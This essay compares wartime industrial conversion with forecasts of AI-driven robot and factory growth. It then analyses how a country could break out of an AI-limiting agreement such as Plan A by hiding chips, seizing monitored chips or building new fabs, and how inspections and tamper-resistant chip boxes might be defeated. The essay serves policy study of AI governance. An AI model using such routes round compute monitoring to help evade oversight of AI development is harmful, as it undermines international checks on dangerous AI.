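A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expected a much longer wait. The speaker thought that today's humanoids are nowhere near a working prototype, and that getting from a prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that robots will be able to do most manual work by the end of 2027, so a reader who doubts this would need to move its dates later.

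### Factories that build factories

Once robots can make more robots, output could compound without new workers. Before then, Forethought expects a stage in which AI directs human labour. It estimates that coaching workers better would double physical output, running firms better would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together and rounded down, these make a one-time tenfold gain.

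For the robot stage, Forethought estimates a doubling time by comparing what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturing added value equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought then assumes that AI control makes everything two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. It gets about the same answer by calculating how quickly a robot could earn back its cost.

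The first calculation treats makers of food and medicines as if they could make machine tools. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note", and the note's appendix ends by estimating more loosely that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". "Once a year" is best read as the optimistic end of that range.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from better data. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one uses. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while making enough steel, power, machines and robots to sustain that growth. At that rate, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years after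 allowing for construction delays. If people consume half of the output, it doubles every 20 months.

These figures describe an economy that already has robots and automated factories. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in two more. Robot output would rise much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Arms output likewise grew far faster than industry as a whole during the war.

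Binder also finds that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate. This finding addresses high prices better than physical shortages, because an industry-wide average can hide dependence on a machine that only one company makes, such as ASML's. For a few years, no price would buy many more of those machines.

The war matters much less to some of these forecasts than to others:

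| Forecast | What comes from the war | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Car plants can switch products; about three years to high output | AI managers convert plants three to five times faster |
| Shulman | A country can convert its industry within several years | AI directs every worker and replaces most skilled labour |
| Forethought | Nothing | AI runs machines and makes them two to four times as productive |
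| Binder | Nothing | AI can do all human work, using existing methods |
| Epoch AI | A demand shock speeds growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times | Robots can do most manual work, but people manage production |

### Which wartime delays could AI shorten?

AI would help most with information, which the War Production Board badly lacked in 1942. *AI 2027* describes AIs that follow every part from every supplier and talk workers through each step. Even much weaker systems should be able to predict when an assembly plant will run out of tank tracks. Such warnings could save months across a large programme, though generals could still reject the figures, as they did in 1942.

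AI would also speed up engineering, but engineering took only about 14 percent of the hours Ford spent on its first 372 changes to the B-24, and retooling took the rest. AI might have designed simpler tools or grouped the changes better, but toolmakers would still have had to cut the metal. Chrysler's planners laid out the tank arsenal in little more than a month, so perfect planning could not have saved much of the 18 months before the arsenal was fully operating.

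Learning on the factory floor is more promising. If AI coaching had cut the time between a new aircraft plant's first plane and full operation from 13 months to three, the total time to full operation would have fallen from 31 months to 21. That is only about one and a half times as fast. A fivefold speedup would require completing the whole process, including the building, the machines and the first product, in about six months.

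Companies can build factories almost that quickly, as Tesla did in Shanghai. *AI 2027* also cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though it takes the claim "with a massive grain of salt". But Musk was installing chips that other companies had already made. Managers who wanted ten times as many reducers would have to wait for grinding machines, and the makers of those machines would need to expand too. AI could order the machines earlier than human managers did in 1940, and that alone might save half a year.

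Political delays, such as the nine months Washington took to stop car production, do not depend on intelligence in the same way. The scenario removes them by assuming that its AI company is worth $10 trillion and can buy the car plants, that their owners are eager to sell, and that the government waives its rules. A rich enough buyer could well overcome the reluctance carmakers showed in 1941. But the rules are a political choice, and a government could waive them for human managers too.

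These savings make it reasonable to expect AI managers to convert a plant two or three times as fast as wartime managers did. Five times as fast is possible for one favoured plant with its parts on order. A national programme could match that only if the suppliers of parts and tools sped up just as much, and the war record gives no reason to think they could. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, guessed that a self-sufficient robot economy would take about ten years after superintelligence, while Alexander and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expected it to take one year. The wartime lags do not settle that dispute, because a self-sufficient economy would also have to make its own chips.

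### Hidden chips and Plan A

The same lags matter for breakout, a term from nuclear arms control. Here it means the rapid expansion of AI capacity by a country that leaves or violates an agreement to limit AI. The country could use chips it has hidden, take over chips that inspectors have been watching, or make new ones.

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Unlike the group's *AI 2027*, this scenario is a recommendation, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, summarises the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and power use, and move them to data centres that both sides could audit. Engineers would need a year or two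 to finish the monitoring technology.

The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a country hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to develop dangerous AI, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI research depends on computing power, and an appendix to *AI 2027* uses the simple rule that a cluster with 5 percent of the original computing power does research about 5 percent as fast. By that rule, work that would take two months with all of a country's chips would take 11 years with the hidden ones, and many of those would wear out before then.

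The estimate holds only if nobody finds a much more efficient way to train AI. One critic of the AI Futures Project plan argues that researchers probably will, and that governments should therefore restrict the sharing of AI research as well as chips. Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, and relies instead on adding computing power to monitored data centres. A hidden project could use any published idea but would still need its own chips and the power to run them.

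Ordinary computers are a less likely loophole. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Even the Chinese government could hardly use that many in secret.

### One month, one year and three years

Plan A's figure of a decade applies to a country that cheats while inspectors are still at work. A government that expelled them could start using its monitored chips within days or weeks. Inspections would warn the other side but would not remove the chips. An agreement could make seizure harder by sealing each chip in a tamper-resistant box that checks whether the chip's owner is following the rules, an idea that *AI 2027* also describes. It is unclear how long a government that holds the chip would need to defeat such a box.

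The example below shows how much each source of chips could add. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI chips, and the agreement lets it use ten of them to develop advanced AI. Existing fabs deliver another five units a month. After the breakout, the government takes every chip. From the ninth month, diverting capacity from phones and PCs increases the supply of new chips by 50 to 100 percent. The last column shows a country that can get only a tenth as many new chips because it has lost its foreign suppliers.

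| Time after breakout | Units available with normal supply | Units available with a tenth of the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10 | 10 |
| One month | 105 | about 101 |
| One year | 170–180 | 107–108 |
| Three years | 350–420 | 125–132 |

The numbers are invented, apart from the range for diverted capacity, and they leave out chips that wear out and fabs already under construction. But the order of events would be much the same with different numbers. The country gets a tenfold increase in the first month, almost all of it from chips it already had. New production then takes three years to multiply that by about four, even with normal supply, and the country would also need the data centres and electricity to run the extra chips. Hidden chips add 1.5 units, or about nine days of normal deliveries. A fab ordered on the day of the breakout adds almost nothing, because its first chips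 would not be running in servers for at least 30 months.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble computing power equal to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, including new hardware costing about $230 billion a year. In 100 days, the project could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations, 15,000 times the figure *AI 2027* gives for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

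The war is therefore a poor guide to the first month of a breakout but a better one to the third year. Roosevelt had few weapons to redirect in May 1940, so he had to wait for factories to produce them. A government breaking an AI agreement would have most of its capacity on the first day, and its rivals would have weeks rather than years to respond. By the third year, the outcome would depend on who still had working fabs, suppliers and power plants.

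China would be in a weak position by then if it relied on its own factories. IFP, a Washington think tank, put Chinese AI chip output at 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. "American production" must mean chips designed by American companies, since Taiwan makes most of them. A blockade of the island would therefore hurt the United States badly too. A country with few chips of its own has good reason to prefer an agreement to an open race, and Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason China might accept Plan A.

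A breakout using robots would be slower and easier to see. Plan A would confine AI-driven industrial growth to monitored zones because small differences in growth rates compound. If America grew 150 percent a year and China 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. A country that left the zones would still need at least six to ten months to retool its car plants and, by Epoch AI's estimates, two years or more to get enough reducers. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

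Plan A makes a sudden breakout in computing more dangerous over time. It keeps adding chips to monitored data centres during the 2030s, so the later a government expelled the inspectors, the more chips it would seize. Some commenters on the AI Futures Project plan would rather restrict the supply of chips and so slow the improvement of algorithms. One of them thinks this could provide 15 to 30 more years. A country that broke such an agreement would have fewer chips to seize in the first month and, if the limits had also kept fabs from being built, would need years to make more.
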